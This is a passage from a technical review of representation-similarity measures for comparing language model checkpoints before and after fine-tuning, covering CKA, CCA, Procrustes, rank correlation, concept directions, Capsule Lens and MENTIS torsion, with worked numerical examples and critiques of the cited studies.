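CCA also has the more basic problem that it gives the same score after any invertible linear map, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure with this property can't distinguish representations once the number of dimensions reaches the number of inputs. With 200 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated models would usually get a perfect CCA score. Two later versions reduce the influence of noisy directions. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) discards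 the low-variance components first, and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the activations.

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on networks with the same design but different random starting weights. Under a good measure, layer 5 of one network should be most similar to layer 5 of the other. CKA matched the layers reliably, but the CCA measures didn't. This result did much to establish CKA, but matching layers across separately trained networks is a much coarser task than finding what fine-tuning changed.

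### Rank correlation of dissimilarity matrices

Neuroscientists compare brain recordings by asking which stimuli each brain region treats as alike, and the same method works for models. For each model, the researcher calculates the dissimilarity of every pair of inputs, often as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their activations. The score is the Spearman correlation between the two lists of dissimilarities, which compares only their ranks. The example has six pairs, and tied values share the average of their ranks:

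| Pair | Reference | Rank | Tuned | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.0198 | 1.5 | 0.0198 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.9802 | 3.5 | 2.0000 | 5.5 |
| 1 and 4 | 2.0000 | 5.5 | 1.9802 | 3.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.0000 | 5.5 | 1.9802 | 3.5 |
| 2 and 4 | 1.9802 | 3.5 | 2.0000 | 5.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.0198 | 1.5 | 0.0198 | 1.5 |

The average rank is 3.5, and in each model the squared differences from that average add up to 16. Multiplying each pair's two differences and adding the products gives 8, so the correlation is $8/16 = 0.5$.

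The score drops sharply when the concept is lost because it depends on the ranking of the dissimilarities. No dissimilarity changed by more than about 1 per cent, and the Pearson correlation of the same numbers is 0.9998. If the second coordinate were 0.005 and −0.005 instead of 0.5 and −0.5, the dissimilarities would change by only 0.000002, and the Spearman correlation would still be 0.5. A rank-based score can therefore make a negligible difference look large. Reporting the typical change in dissimilarity next to the correlation would make this visible.

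The same problem affects a recent argument that CKA understates the effects of post-training. In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of 23 models with up to 7 billion parameters, using four sets of 50 prompts. Average drift was 25.1 per cent when measured as 1 minus the Spearman correlation, and 12.9 per cent as 1 minus CKA. For the Llama models, the figures were 34.0 and 6.5 per cent. The two measures are on different scales, so the ratio between them can't show how much change CKA missed, though it may well have missed some because it weights the largest components so heavily. By Raju's formula, the four-prompt example has a drift of 50 per cent.

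The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. A thousand inputs give about 500,000 pairs, which is easy to handle, while 10,000 give about 50 million. Centring also matters, because cosines depend on the origin. If all the activations share a large common component, every pair will look similar until the researcher subtracts it.

### The spread of one model's activations

Two further measures describe each checkpoint separately. Both are computed from the eigenvalues $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ of the activation covariance matrix, which are the variances along the principal components. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) apply both measures to language models in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, using the activations at the last token of each input.

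RankMe is a version of effective rank, an estimate of how many directions the activations make use of. With $p_i=\sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$ as the share of variance along component $i$,

$$\text{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

RankMe is 50 when variance is spread evenly over 50 directions, and 1 when all the variance is in one direction. Unlike Nakamura's effective rank, RankMe doesn't depend on a 95 per cent cutoff.

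Alpha-ReQ measures how quickly the eigenvalues shrink by fitting them to a power law, $\sigma_i\propto i^{-\alpha}$, and estimating $\alpha$ from the slope of $\log\sigma_i$ against $\log i$. The tenth component has a tenth of the first component's variance when $\alpha=1$ and a hundredth when $\alpha=2$. A higher $\alpha$ means that the variance is concentrated in fewer directions. Real spectra follow a power law only approximately, so the estimate can depend on which components are included in the fit.

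Neither measure requires the models to have matching coordinates or even the same width. Alpha-ReQ is easier to compare across widths, because RankMe's maximum is the number of dimensions. Computing the measures takes one eigenvalue calculation per model and layer. Li and colleagues used both to track how training stages expand or compress a model's activations.

However, neither measure depends on which input produced which activation. In the four-prompt example, the tuned model has the same four points as the reference model, with two prompts swapped, so RankMe stays at 1.06 and alpha-ReQ stays at 6.6. A change in either measure shows that the shape of the activations has changed, but if neither changes, that is weak evidence that the representation stayed the same.

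### What the measures leave out

The table shows whether transforming only one model's activations changes each measure. For the two measures of spread, it compares one model before and after the transformation.

| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Four-prompt example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | no change | no change | changes | 0.9999 |
| Squared Procrustes distance | no change | changes | changes | 2 |
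| The same, normalised | no change | no change | changes | 0.020 |
| Average canonical correlation | no change | no change | no change | 0.5 |
| Rank correlation of cosine dissimilarities | no change | no change | changes | 0.5 |
| RankMe | no change | no change | changes | 1.06 in both |
| Alpha-ReQ | no change | no change | changes | 6.6 in both |
| Direct subtraction, squared | changes | changes | changes | 2 |

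"Changes" means that at least some transformations of that kind change the score. In the last column, no difference is a score of 1 for CKA and the correlations, and 0 for the distances.

The right invariances for a similarity measure depend on which transformations leave the model's function unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues give the example of an ordinary layer that multiplies its input $X$ by weights $W$. Replacing $X$ with $XA$ and $W$ with $A^{-1}W$ gives the same output for any invertible $A$. They reject this as a reason to prefer CCA, which is invariant to all such changes, partly because training depends on the relative sizes of different directions. Networks with different starting weights also tend to develop similar high-variance components, which suggests that those sizes carry information.

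Another reason to focus on rotations is that a transformer's residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's behaviour, as Elhage and colleagues describe. The starting vectors, and the output of every matrix that adds to the stream, are multiplied by a rotation matrix $R$. Every matrix that takes input from the stream is changed to apply $R^\top$ first, which undoes the rotation, so the computation inside each layer stays the same.

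Whether one can rotate a model's internal vectors and adjust its weights to match without changing its outputs depends on the normalisation step, which rescales the vector before each layer uses it. Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, a value that rotation doesn't change. RMSNorm also multiplies each entry by a learned number, but one can move those numbers into the next weight matrix before rotating. The outputs then agree up to rounding error. GPT-2 uses an older step that also subtracts the average of the entries, so one must first move that subtraction into the weights. Gemma 2 also normalises each layer's output, with learned multipliers that generally rule out an arbitrary rotation. Even in models that allow any rotation, a general invertible map would not preserve the outputs because it changes the vectors' relative lengths.

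Any measure that depends on individual coordinates can therefore show a large change between two models that behave identically. Direct subtraction is one such measure, and Raju's feature-split score is another. The score divides the activation's entries into two random halves, calculates a dissimilarity matrix from each half and correlates the two matrices. Raju presents its sensitivity to rotation as an advantage, because fine-tuning might reorganise a representation in ways that CKA can't detect. But rotating the activations doesn't change what the model does if the weights are adjusted to match, so this sensitivity is only useful if real reorganisations tend to alter the score too. Rotation also can't explain Raju's results for the 23 models, because the formula given for that comparison correlates dissimilarity matrices from the two models, and cosine dissimilarities stay the same under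 rotation.

Coordinate-dependent measures are still useful for a tuned model and its direct reference, unless someone has rotated the weights before release.

Invariance also has a drawback, since a measure that doesn't change with uniform scaling will miss growth in the overall size of the activations. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) shows that CKA can fall when a relabelling of the outputs has destroyed no information. Mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, stayed the same. Mutual information may therefore suit a study of information content, but it can mislead a study of concept directions, because swapping prompts 3 and 4 in the example also preserves all the information.

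### How the measures performed in tests

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) judged the measures by whether they responded to changes that affect what a network can do. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest, and counted the change as detectable once the measured difference exceeded that between two BERT models pretrained from different random seeds. They used a probe for the sentiment of film reviews to measure how much useful information the deletions had removed.

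| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy, from 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Procrustes | about 85 per cent | 70 per cent |
| CKA | 97 per cent | 63 per cent |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the probe had lost most of its advantage over chance before CKA detected the damage. These thresholds don't carry over directly to checkpoint comparisons, because two separately pretrained models usually differ much more than a tuned model and its reference. A smaller benchmark difference would have made all three measures look more sensitive. PWCCA also failed a test in the other direction, measuring a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models than between one model's seventh layer and any of its other layers.

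Another of their tests is closer to ordinary fine-tuning. It used 100 copies of BERT, fine-tuned on the same task from one pretrained model but with different random seeds. The copies performed similarly on that task, but their accuracy on a set of unusual examples ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent. The researchers checked whether copies whose representations differed more from the best copy's also had a larger gap in accuracy on the unusual examples. The rank correlation was 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. All three measures used activations from ordinary examples, so they provided some information about performance on inputs outside the comparison. But when the models also had different pretraining seeds and the researchers used other unusual examples, no correlation exceeded 0.25.

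Low-variance directions matter in larger models too. When Li and colleagues removed the ten largest components from the representations of OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on science questions fell only from 0.970 to 0.966. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 0.155. Five Pythia and OLMo models of other sizes showed the same pattern. The directions that dominate CKA can therefore be the ones that matter least for a task.

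CKA can also be far too low. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) analysed what happens when part of a dataset moves away from the rest. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, they proved that as the distance grows, CKA between the original and altered activations approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\mathbb{E}_{x\in S}[x]\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_{x\in X}[\lVert x\rVert^2]}\cdot\sqrt{D},$$

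where $S$ is the part that stays put, $\rho$ is its share of the inputs, and $D$ is an estimate of how many dimensions the original activations occupy. Because CKA centres the data, moving every input but one has the same effect as moving that one the opposite way. Suppose that one input in 1,000 moves very far, that it originally had an average length, and that $D$ is 16. CKA then falls from 1 to about 0.004, although 999 activations haven't changed. If the next layer's weights are at right angles to the movement, the model's output needn't change either.

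Outliers have misled researchers. Davari and colleagues recount how earlier work found surprisingly high CKA between the later layers of large networks, which turned out to come from a few dominant inputs. They also developed a procedure that raises or lowers CKA without substantially changing a network's behaviour. Recalculating CKA without the few longest activation vectors is a quick check for accidental outliers, but it wouldn't protect against someone who trains a model to get a particular score.

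Cloos and colleagues started with random numbers and adjusted them until they scored highly against recordings from monkeys' brains. The adjusted data could reach a CKA close to 1 without encoding the task as well as the recordings did. On one dataset they examined in detail, a high Procrustes similarity guaranteed a high CKA, but not vice versa. What counted as a good score also varied by dataset. An angular Procrustes score of 0.5 could be good on one, while another required more than 0.8. These results come from brain recordings, but CKA's bias towards high-variance components follows from its formula, so it also applies to language models.

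The broadest comparison is *ReSi*, by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024). It applies six tests to 24 measures on language, vision and graph networks. Two tests check whether differences in representation match differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Others compare networks that should differ because of how they were trained, for example on random labels or with artificial clues to the answer. The rest compare layers at different depths. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs.

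CKA ranked first on average, but its results were uneven. On one BERT task, it did well at ordering layers by depth (0.96, where 1 is perfect) but poorly at separating networks that relied on artificial clues to different degrees (0.38). Measures that compare each input's nearest neighbours reached 0.64 on the second test. *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of fine-tuning, describes a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models.

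Rescaling the activations also changed the results in ReSi. The researchers tested Procrustes distance with and without first normalising the activations to a common overall size. The normalised version scored 0.49 at separating BERT models by how many of their training labels were random, while the unnormalised version scored 0.86. The overall size evidently carried information that normalisation removed.

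ReSi's results seem to favour CKA for language models, while Ding and colleagues' results favour Procrustes. Neither study settles which better compares a modern assistant with its previous checkpoint. ReSi's language models were BERT, a smaller variant of BERT and the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, all fine-tuned as classifiers, and every test except the one on layer depth used only the last layer. The evidence favours Procrustes for detecting changes in low-variance directions, because its formula gives those directions more weight and it did better in both the deletion and fine-tuning tests. That sensitivity also makes it more prone to false alarms from small, harmless variation.

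A sensible report would therefore give CKA as an angle, Procrustes distance with and without normalisation, and the change in RankMe, each at every layer. It should also repeat CKA after removing the largest components from both models. In the four-prompt example, removing the first component lowers CKA from 0.9999 to 0. In a real model, the remaining components will include noise as well as concepts, so a fall in CKA after this step could reflect either and is a reason to look further.

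None of these numbers shows what changed. Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *Beyond Scalars*, where they break down the similarity between vision models into individual concepts. In the four-prompt example, only the calculation that used the concept's labels showed that the concept had been lost.

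## Measuring change in one named concept

To measure how training changed a model's representation of a particular concept, researchers must choose the concept beforehand and collect inputs with and without it. The result then concerns something specific, such as refusal or sycophancy. They have compared two checkpoints by the concept's direction, the region its examples occupy, and how activations change direction from layer to layer.

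### Two ways to find a direction

The difference of means, $v=\mu_+-\mu_-$, is the simpler way to find a direction, and it is computed separately for each checkpoint. The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones because they define the contrast. To find a direction for counting in Gemma 2 2B, *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) averages the activations at counting words and subtracts the average activation at other words in the same sentences. Because both averages come from the same sentences, much of the shared context cancels out.

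A linear probe finds a direction by learning to classify. In the usual version, logistic regression, the estimated probability that an activation $h$ shows the concept is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}} .$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The probe's direction is $w$.

A linear probe's direction usually differs from the difference of means, because it also depends on how activations scatter around their group averages. If both groups follow a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best linear classifier has the direction $w\propto\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$. For example, if the averages are (3, 1) and (−1, 1), the difference of means is (4, 0). If each coordinate also has a variance of 1 within each group, and the correlation between the two coordinates is 0.8, the probe's direction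 is proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees from the difference of means. The negative weight on the second coordinate cancels some of the scatter that the two coordinates share.

If fine-tuning removed this correlation but left both averages in place, the probe's direction would turn by 39 degrees, while the difference of means wouldn't change. When a probe can classify every training example correctly, larger weights always fit slightly better, so the length of $w$ depends on the penalty the researcher sets and isn't a measure of separation. Differences of means are therefore better for comparing distances and angles, while probes are better for testing whether a classifier can still read the concept from the activations.

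Either kind of direction can look weak because of where the researcher measured it. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) tested concept directions by steering, or adding a direction to a model's activations to change its output. Slight changes to the token positions and layers used for extraction made it possible to steer hundreds of concepts that had seemed unsteerable. If a concept seems to disappear after fine-tuning, it may have moved to a different layer or token position.

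### Ratio, angle and shift

A small example shows what the basic measures capture. Here are the average activations of a concept's positive and negative examples in two checkpoints, with equal numbers of each:

| | Positive mean | Negative mean | Difference | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | (3, 1) | (−1, 1) | (4, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Tuned model | (2, 3) | (−1, −1) | (3, 4) | (0.5, 1) |

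The separation ratio divides the length of the tuned difference by the length of the reference difference:

$$r=\frac{\lVert v_{\text{tuned}}\rVert}{\lVert v_{\text{ref}}\rVert}=\frac{5}{4}=1.25 .$$

The angle between the two differences comes from their cosine similarity:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{v_{\text{ref}}\cdot v_{\text{tuned}}}{\lVert v_{\text{ref}}\rVert\,\lVert v_{\text{tuned}}\rVert}=\frac{12}{20}=0.6,\qquad \theta\approx 53^\circ .$$

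The projection shift is how far the average activation $m$ moved along the reference direction. Here $m$ is the midpoint:

$$s=\frac{(m_{\text{tuned}}-m_{\text{ref}})\cdot v_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert v_{\text{ref}}\rVert}=-0.5 .$$

By these measures, the concept's two groups moved 25 per cent farther apart, the line between them turned by 53 degrees, and the activations moved slightly towards the negative side of the old direction. All three results describe the same fine-tune, so reporting only one could mislead readers.

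Elcock and colleagues report the separation ratio for seven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking. A ratio of 1.25 means that the two averages are farther apart after fine-tuning, but the concept isn't necessarily easier to detect, because detection also depends on the scatter within each group. Suppose the distance between the averages grows from 4 to 5, while the standard deviation along the line between them grows from 1 to 2. The separation then falls from 4 standard deviations to 2.5. If the activations are normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the averages would misclassify 2.3 per cent of examples before fine-tuning and 10.6 per cent after it. Elcock and colleagues treat a lower ratio as a loss of separability, but the ratio alone isn't enough to show that.

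A ratio of 1.25 could also mean that all the activations grew by a quarter. It doesn't show that behaviour changed, either. Elcock and colleagues found that changes in separation correlated with changes in behaviour, but the correlations were negative for two of the seven concepts, so a higher ratio doesn't always go with more of the behaviour.

A cosine of 0.6, which is an angle of 53 degrees, means that 60 per cent of the tuned difference's length lies along the old direction. Whether this is a large change depends partly on the number of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.6 would be strong evidence that the directions are related. The old direction could also still work at that angle. The base model's backtracking direction, for example, still worked in the reasoning-tuned model despite an angle of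 42 degrees.

The angle is unreliable when either separation is small, because a tiny change in the averages can rotate the difference by a large angle. In the four-prompt example, the tuned difference was zero, so it had no direction. Limited samples also add error, so two estimates of the same direction will not match exactly.

Multiplying the ratio by the cosine gives $1.25\times 0.6=0.75$, the share of the original separation that remains along the reference direction, where the distance between the groups fell from 4 to 3. A developer who kept using a detector built from the reference model would therefore find the concept less distinct after fine-tuning, although a new detector built from the tuned model could show it to be more distinct.

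**The projection shift.** The shift of −0.5 is the average of two different changes along the old direction: the positive mean fell from 3 to 2, while the negative mean stayed at −1. If the old detector flags anything above the original midpoint of 1, and the standard deviation along the old direction is still 1, it will now miss about 16 per cent of positive examples instead of 2.3 per cent. Its false alarm rate won't change. Reporting each group's shift is more informative than reporting only the midpoint's.

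Once researchers have a direction, they can also measure the projection shift on ordinary prompts, without positive or negative labels. For example, they might compute a sycophancy direction in the reference model, run both checkpoints on neutral questions, and check whether the tuned model's activations have moved along that direction. This would be a convenient early warning if such movement reliably meant that the model had become more sycophantic.

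*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) gives a reason for caution. The researchers fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each towards a different trait, and measured each copy's average activation shift from the base model at layer 31 over 50 neutral prompts. One direction common to all the copies accounted for about half of each shift's length. Largely because of this direction, all 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosine similarity. Even traits that were opposites in behavioural tests didn't produce opposite shifts. Of six broad factors in the models' behaviour, only empathy reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict.

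If a trait's direction overlaps with the common direction, almost any fine-tune will seem to move the model along that trait. A shift of −0.5 is therefore not enough to conclude that training suppressed the concept. Subtracting the average shift of other fine-tunes is a sensible precaution because it removes the common part. This experiment used one base model and one layer, so the common part may be smaller in other settings. Supervised fine-tuning of a base model might produce a large general change that further tuning of a finished assistant would not.

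### When examples move differently

An average shift describes how a concept changed well only if the concept's examples moved in roughly the same way. In *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025) follow individual examples in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images and captions them. They fine-tuned it separately on image data about places, colours and sentiments, then compared each tuned model with the original.

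The researcher chooses a word, such as "bus" or "person", and records one activation for each image whose caption contains it. K-means clustering sorts these activations into groups, and the average of each group serves as a concept. Multiplying this average by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every word in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring words label the concept. A concept within "bus" might have "street" and "station" among its labels.

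If image $m$ has activation $a_m$ in the original model and $b_m$ in the tuned one, the shift vector for concept $k$ is

$$\Delta_k=\frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m\in A_k}(b_m-a_m),$$

where $A_k$ is the set of images for which concept $k$ was the most active in the original model. Unlike the projection shift, this vector retains movement in every direction. It also requires each image to have a matching activation in both models.

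Khayatan and colleagues matched each concept in the original model to the most similar concept in the tuned model, then compared the two concepts' word lists to see how much the concept had changed. Some concepts kept most of their words and became slightly more specialised, while others shared few words with their closest match. Tuning on places added words such as "district" and "crossing" to the concepts for "bus", although these words weren't explicitly in the vocabulary used to select the training data. The overlap between the lists fell as training went on.

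The researchers then added each shift vector to its original concept and found that this could reconstruct most of the tuned model's concepts. The result is less surprising than it sounds. With k-means, a concept is the average original activation of its images. Adding the average change gives the average tuned activation of the same images:

$$\frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m\in A_k}a_m+\frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m\in A_k}(b_m-a_m)=\frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m\in A_k}b_m .$$

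Successful reconstruction therefore shows that images grouped together before fine-tuning largely stayed together afterwards. Calculating the shift requires the tuned model's activations, so this result isn't evidence that the change could have been predicted.

Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025) report on the paper's project page that reconstruction worked better for concepts whose examples moved in similar directions. If two images both move by (2, 0), their average shift is also (2, 0) and describes each exactly. If one moves by (2, 0) and the other by (0, 2), the average is (1, 1), which describes neither. A low average similarity between individual shifts suggests that a single number or vector for the concept hides too much of the variation between examples.

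### Regions: Capsule Lens

Capsule Lens, the method of Tang and colleagues, fits its cone-shaped regions, called capsules, to a concept's positive examples alone. For positive examples $x_1,\ldots,x_m$, a capsule's axis is

$$a=\frac{\bar r}{\lVert\bar r\rVert},\qquad \bar r=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{x_i}{\lVert x_i\rVert}.$$

Its span is the largest cosine distance from the axis to any example,

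$$s_a=\max_i\left(1-\frac{a\cdot x_i}{\lVert x_i\rVert}\right),$$

and its norm band runs from the shortest activation to the longest. A span of 0 would mean that every example pointed along the axis, and a span of 1 would mean that the farthest was at a right angle to it.

Tang and colleagues measure change by fitting a capsule in each checkpoint separately. They report the cosine distance between the two axes and the changes in span, shortest length, longest length, and width of the norm band. These measures can detect changes that the separation ratio misses. For instance, if a concept's examples move closer together without changing their average, the span will fall while the separation ratio stays the same.

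The average coverage of held-out examples was 0.943 across about 260,000 capsules in language models, image encoders and models that handle both text and images. The researchers fitted each capsule to 50 examples and tested it on 50 others.

However, that figure follows almost entirely from the number of examples. If the fitting and test examples come from the same source, a new example has about a 1 in 51 chance of being farther from the axis than all 50 fitting examples. It also has a 1 in 51 chance of being longer than all of them, and the same chance of being shorter. It should therefore fall outside the capsule about 3 times in 51. This estimate ignores two small effects, that an example can break more than one limit and that the axis depends on the fitting examples, but it closely matches the coverage measured in a separate test on visual concepts:

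| Examples used to fit the capsule | Expected coverage | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.885 | 0.878 |
| 50 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| 100 | 0.970 | 0.971 |

The calculation would give the same result for 50 random inputs with no concept in common, so high coverage isn't evidence that concepts are capsule-shaped.

The more demanding check is disentanglement, which Tang and colleagues define as the share of examples inside the capsule that have the concept. Chance is 0.5. In the image encoder of Qwen2-VL-2B, visual concepts scored 0.504 with coverage of 0.946, which implies that a typical capsule also contained about 93 per cent of the images without the concept. One likely reason is that a photograph labelled "dog" also shows grass, people and other things that affect its activation.

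Text concepts scored higher, but reached at most 0.79, for word-based concepts in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the same model, human-labelled word meanings scored 0.566 and the 18 mathematical concepts scored 0.607. Text scores generally fell towards the later layers. If a capsule also contains many inputs without the concept, a change in the capsule is hard to attribute to the concept.

Direction accounts for most of the separation, as the linear view would predict, and the limits on length add little. Across all concept types, the full capsule scored 0.583 for disentanglement, and a cone with the same axis and span but no length limits scored 0.578. A norm band, which limits only length, scored 0.514.

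The span depends heavily on the farthest example. When Tang and colleagues replaced the maximum with the 95th percentile, which excludes only the two or three farthest examples out of 50, the average span shrank by 17 to 29 per cent. The span of "minute" fell by only about 16 per cent after RLVR, so a few examples moving closer could account for that change.

They also provide a better measure, the span curve, which plots the share of examples within each distance of the axis. For the concept "stripes" in one image encoder, the curve rises steeply, levels off and rises steeply again, which indicates two clusters. The overall span of 0.655 does not reveal these clusters. Comparing the whole curve, or at least the median distance, between two checkpoints would show whether most examples had moved or only the farthest.

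The axis has the opposite problem, since it may barely turn when a concept changes. It is the average direction of the positive examples, with no negative examples subtracted, so a large component shared by all activations keeps it pointing nearly the same way. In the earlier example, the positive mean moved from (3, 1) to (2, 3), a turn of 38 degrees. If a third coordinate equals 50 for every input in both models, the positive mean moves from (3, 1, 50) to (2, 3, 50), a turn of less than 3 degrees. The difference of means still turns by 53 degrees, because subtraction removes the shared coordinate. A stable axis is therefore weak evidence that a concept has stayed the same, unless the researcher first subtracts the average activation over a broad set of inputs.

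When capsules were fitted to two separate sets of 50 examples of the same concept, their axes differed by a cosine distance of 0.0141, or roughly 10 degrees. The capsules for both checkpoints should therefore be fitted to the same examples, so that much of this sampling error cancels.

### Paths through the layers: MENTIS

The measures above compare the two checkpoints one layer at a time. *MENTIS* instead compares how activations change from each layer to the next. It studies pairs of models before and after preference training, using LITMUS, a benchmark of 20,439 prompts organised around concepts such as justice, peace and war.

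One of its measures starts with a gradient, the direction in which a small change to an activation would most increase the score of a chosen output. For each prompt, the chosen output $y$ is the first token of the benchmark's reference answer. *MENTIS* applies the unembedding matrix to the activation $h_\ell$ at every layer, as if the model stopped there, and computes

$$v_\ell=\nabla_{h_\ell}\log p_\ell(y)=u_y-\sum_k p_\ell(k)\,u_k .$$

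Here $u_k$ is the unembedding vector for token $k$, and $p_\ell(k)$ is the probability the token would get at layer $\ell$. The second expression follows from the definition of softmax. The gradient points from the probability-weighted average of all tokens' unembedding vectors towards the chosen token's vector.

The turning angle $\omega_\ell$ is the angle between the gradients at layers $\ell$ and $\ell+1$. The total turning is the sum of these angles over all layers, and the change is the difference between the two checkpoints' totals. If a three-layer model has turning angles of 10 and 20 degrees before training and 10 and 35 degrees after it, total turning rises from 30 to 45 degrees. Angles of 35 and 10 degrees would also total 45, so the individual angles are worth reporting too.

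The formula shows that these angles are only loosely connected to a concept. If a model's vocabulary were just "yes" and "no", the gradient for "yes" would always be a positive multiple of $u_{\text{yes}}-u_{\text{no}}$, so it would never turn, whatever training did to the activations. With a real vocabulary, the gradient turns when the set of competing tokens changes from one layer to the next. The angles for prompts about justice therefore reflect how the model arrives at the start of an answer, which isn't the same as how it represents justice.

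The main results of *MENTIS* use a different measure, the torsion norm, which involves no chosen token. Let $C_\ell$ hold the activations of a prompt's $T$ tokens at layer $\ell$, with one row per token and each column centred. The calculation is

$$M_\ell=\frac1T C_\ell^\top C_{\ell+1},\qquad S_\ell=\frac{M_\ell-M_\ell^\top}{2},\qquad \tau_\ell=\lVert S_\ell\rVert_F .$$

The matrix $M_\ell$ records how each coordinate at one layer varies with each coordinate at the next. $S_\ell$ keeps only the asymmetric part of $M_\ell$, such as when coordinate 1 predicts the next layer's coordinate 2 more strongly than coordinate 2 predicts the next layer's coordinate 1. A rotation between layers creates such asymmetry. To make the calculation manageable, *MENTIS* first reduces the activations to 64 principal components.

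The paper interprets the torsion norm as pure rotation, but stretching can also produce it. Suppose that two coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and the next layer merely doubles the second. Then

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0.5&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad S=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.25\\-0.25&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and the torsion norm is about 0.35 although nothing rotated. The formula is also sensitive to scale, since making every activation 10 per cent larger raises the norm by 21 per cent. A difference in torsion between checkpoints could therefore come from rotation, stretching or overall growth.

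*MENTIS* reports that preference training changed torsion by 1.74 for normative concepts, such as justice, and by 1.47 for factual ones. The change in torsion also varied much more between concepts than CKA did, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.64, compared with 0.08 for CKA. The paper concludes that preference training selectively reorganises the representation of concepts related to values.

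The comparison with CKA is weaker than it looks because the two measures use opposite scales. If nothing changed, torsion change would be 0 and CKA would be 1. The coefficient of variation divides the standard deviation by the mean, so it makes variation in scores close to 1 look small. For example, two concepts with CKA scores of 0.90 and 0.98 have a coefficient of variation of 0.04, but if the same results are written as distances, 0.10 and 0.02, it is 0.67. Unless the CKA figure was calculated from distances, the gap between 0.64 and 0.08 may be due more to the choice of scale than to the measures. High variation also doesn't in itself make a measure better, since a noisy measure would vary between concepts too.

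The contrast between normative and factual concepts also has problems. The concept that changed most was war, which the benchmark labels as factual. *MENTIS* suggests that torsion tracks whether a concept is relevant to alignment, whatever its label. That may be right, but this explanation came after the result and makes the hypothesis harder to disprove. Among individual words, "also" changed most in both OLMo 2 and Mistral, and "helpful" and "additional" ranked high in both. Those words fit a change in answer style at least as well as a change in values.

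*MENTIS* reports changes of 0.002 to 0.008 against a baseline of 0.97 to 0.99, which is less than 1 per cent. The figures of 1.74 and 1.47 must therefore be on some other scale. Changes this small can still be real, and the near-zero difference between a model and itself rules out numerical noise. But any further training might produce a larger difference, so connecting the change to preference training would require a comparison with unrelated fine-tuning.

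It is also unclear which models were compared. The paper's appendix lists separate OLMo 2 checkpoints from before and after preference training, but for Mistral and Llama it lists the same checkpoint as both the earlier and the later model. If the list is accurate, two of the four comparisons were between a model and itself and should have shown no change. Yet Mistral's average change on safe prompts was 0.0078, larger than OLMo 2's 0.0059. The list may contain a mistake, but until someone resolves the discrepancy, the OLMo 2 results deserve the most weight.

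*MENTIS* also reports the layer where torsion changed most, as a starting point for later experiments. In OLMo 2 this was layer 29 or 30, with a standard deviation of 0.8 layers across prompts. In Llama it was layer 20 on average, but the standard deviation was 13.4 layers in a 32-layer model, so the average doesn't identify a useful location.

### Choosing a measure

For most comparisons, differences of means and a newly trained probe are the best place to start. They take little compute, their failures are easy to understand, and they contrast inputs with and without the concept. Span curves are a useful addition when the spread of examples matters. Torsion is still experimental.

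| Question | Measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Are the concept's two groups farther apart? | Separation ratio, reported with the scatter in each group | Also rises if all activations grow |
| Can a classifier still detect the concept? | Accuracy of a new probe on new examples | Doesn't show that the model uses the concept |
| Does a detector built on the reference model still work? | Separation along the old direction, and errors at the old threshold | Misses a concept that has moved to a new direction |
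| Has the contrast changed direction? | Angle between the differences of means | Unreliable when either separation is small |
| Have ordinary inputs moved towards the concept? | Projection shift, minus the average shift from other fine-tunes | The remaining shift may still have other causes |
| Did the examples move together? | Similarity between individual shifts | Needs the same inputs in both models |
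| Have the examples become more spread out? | Span curve, after subtracting a common average | Says little if the region also contains most other inputs |
| Has the change from layer to layer altered? | Turning angles or torsion norm | Only loosely connected to a named concept |

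## Finding changed concepts that nobody named in advance

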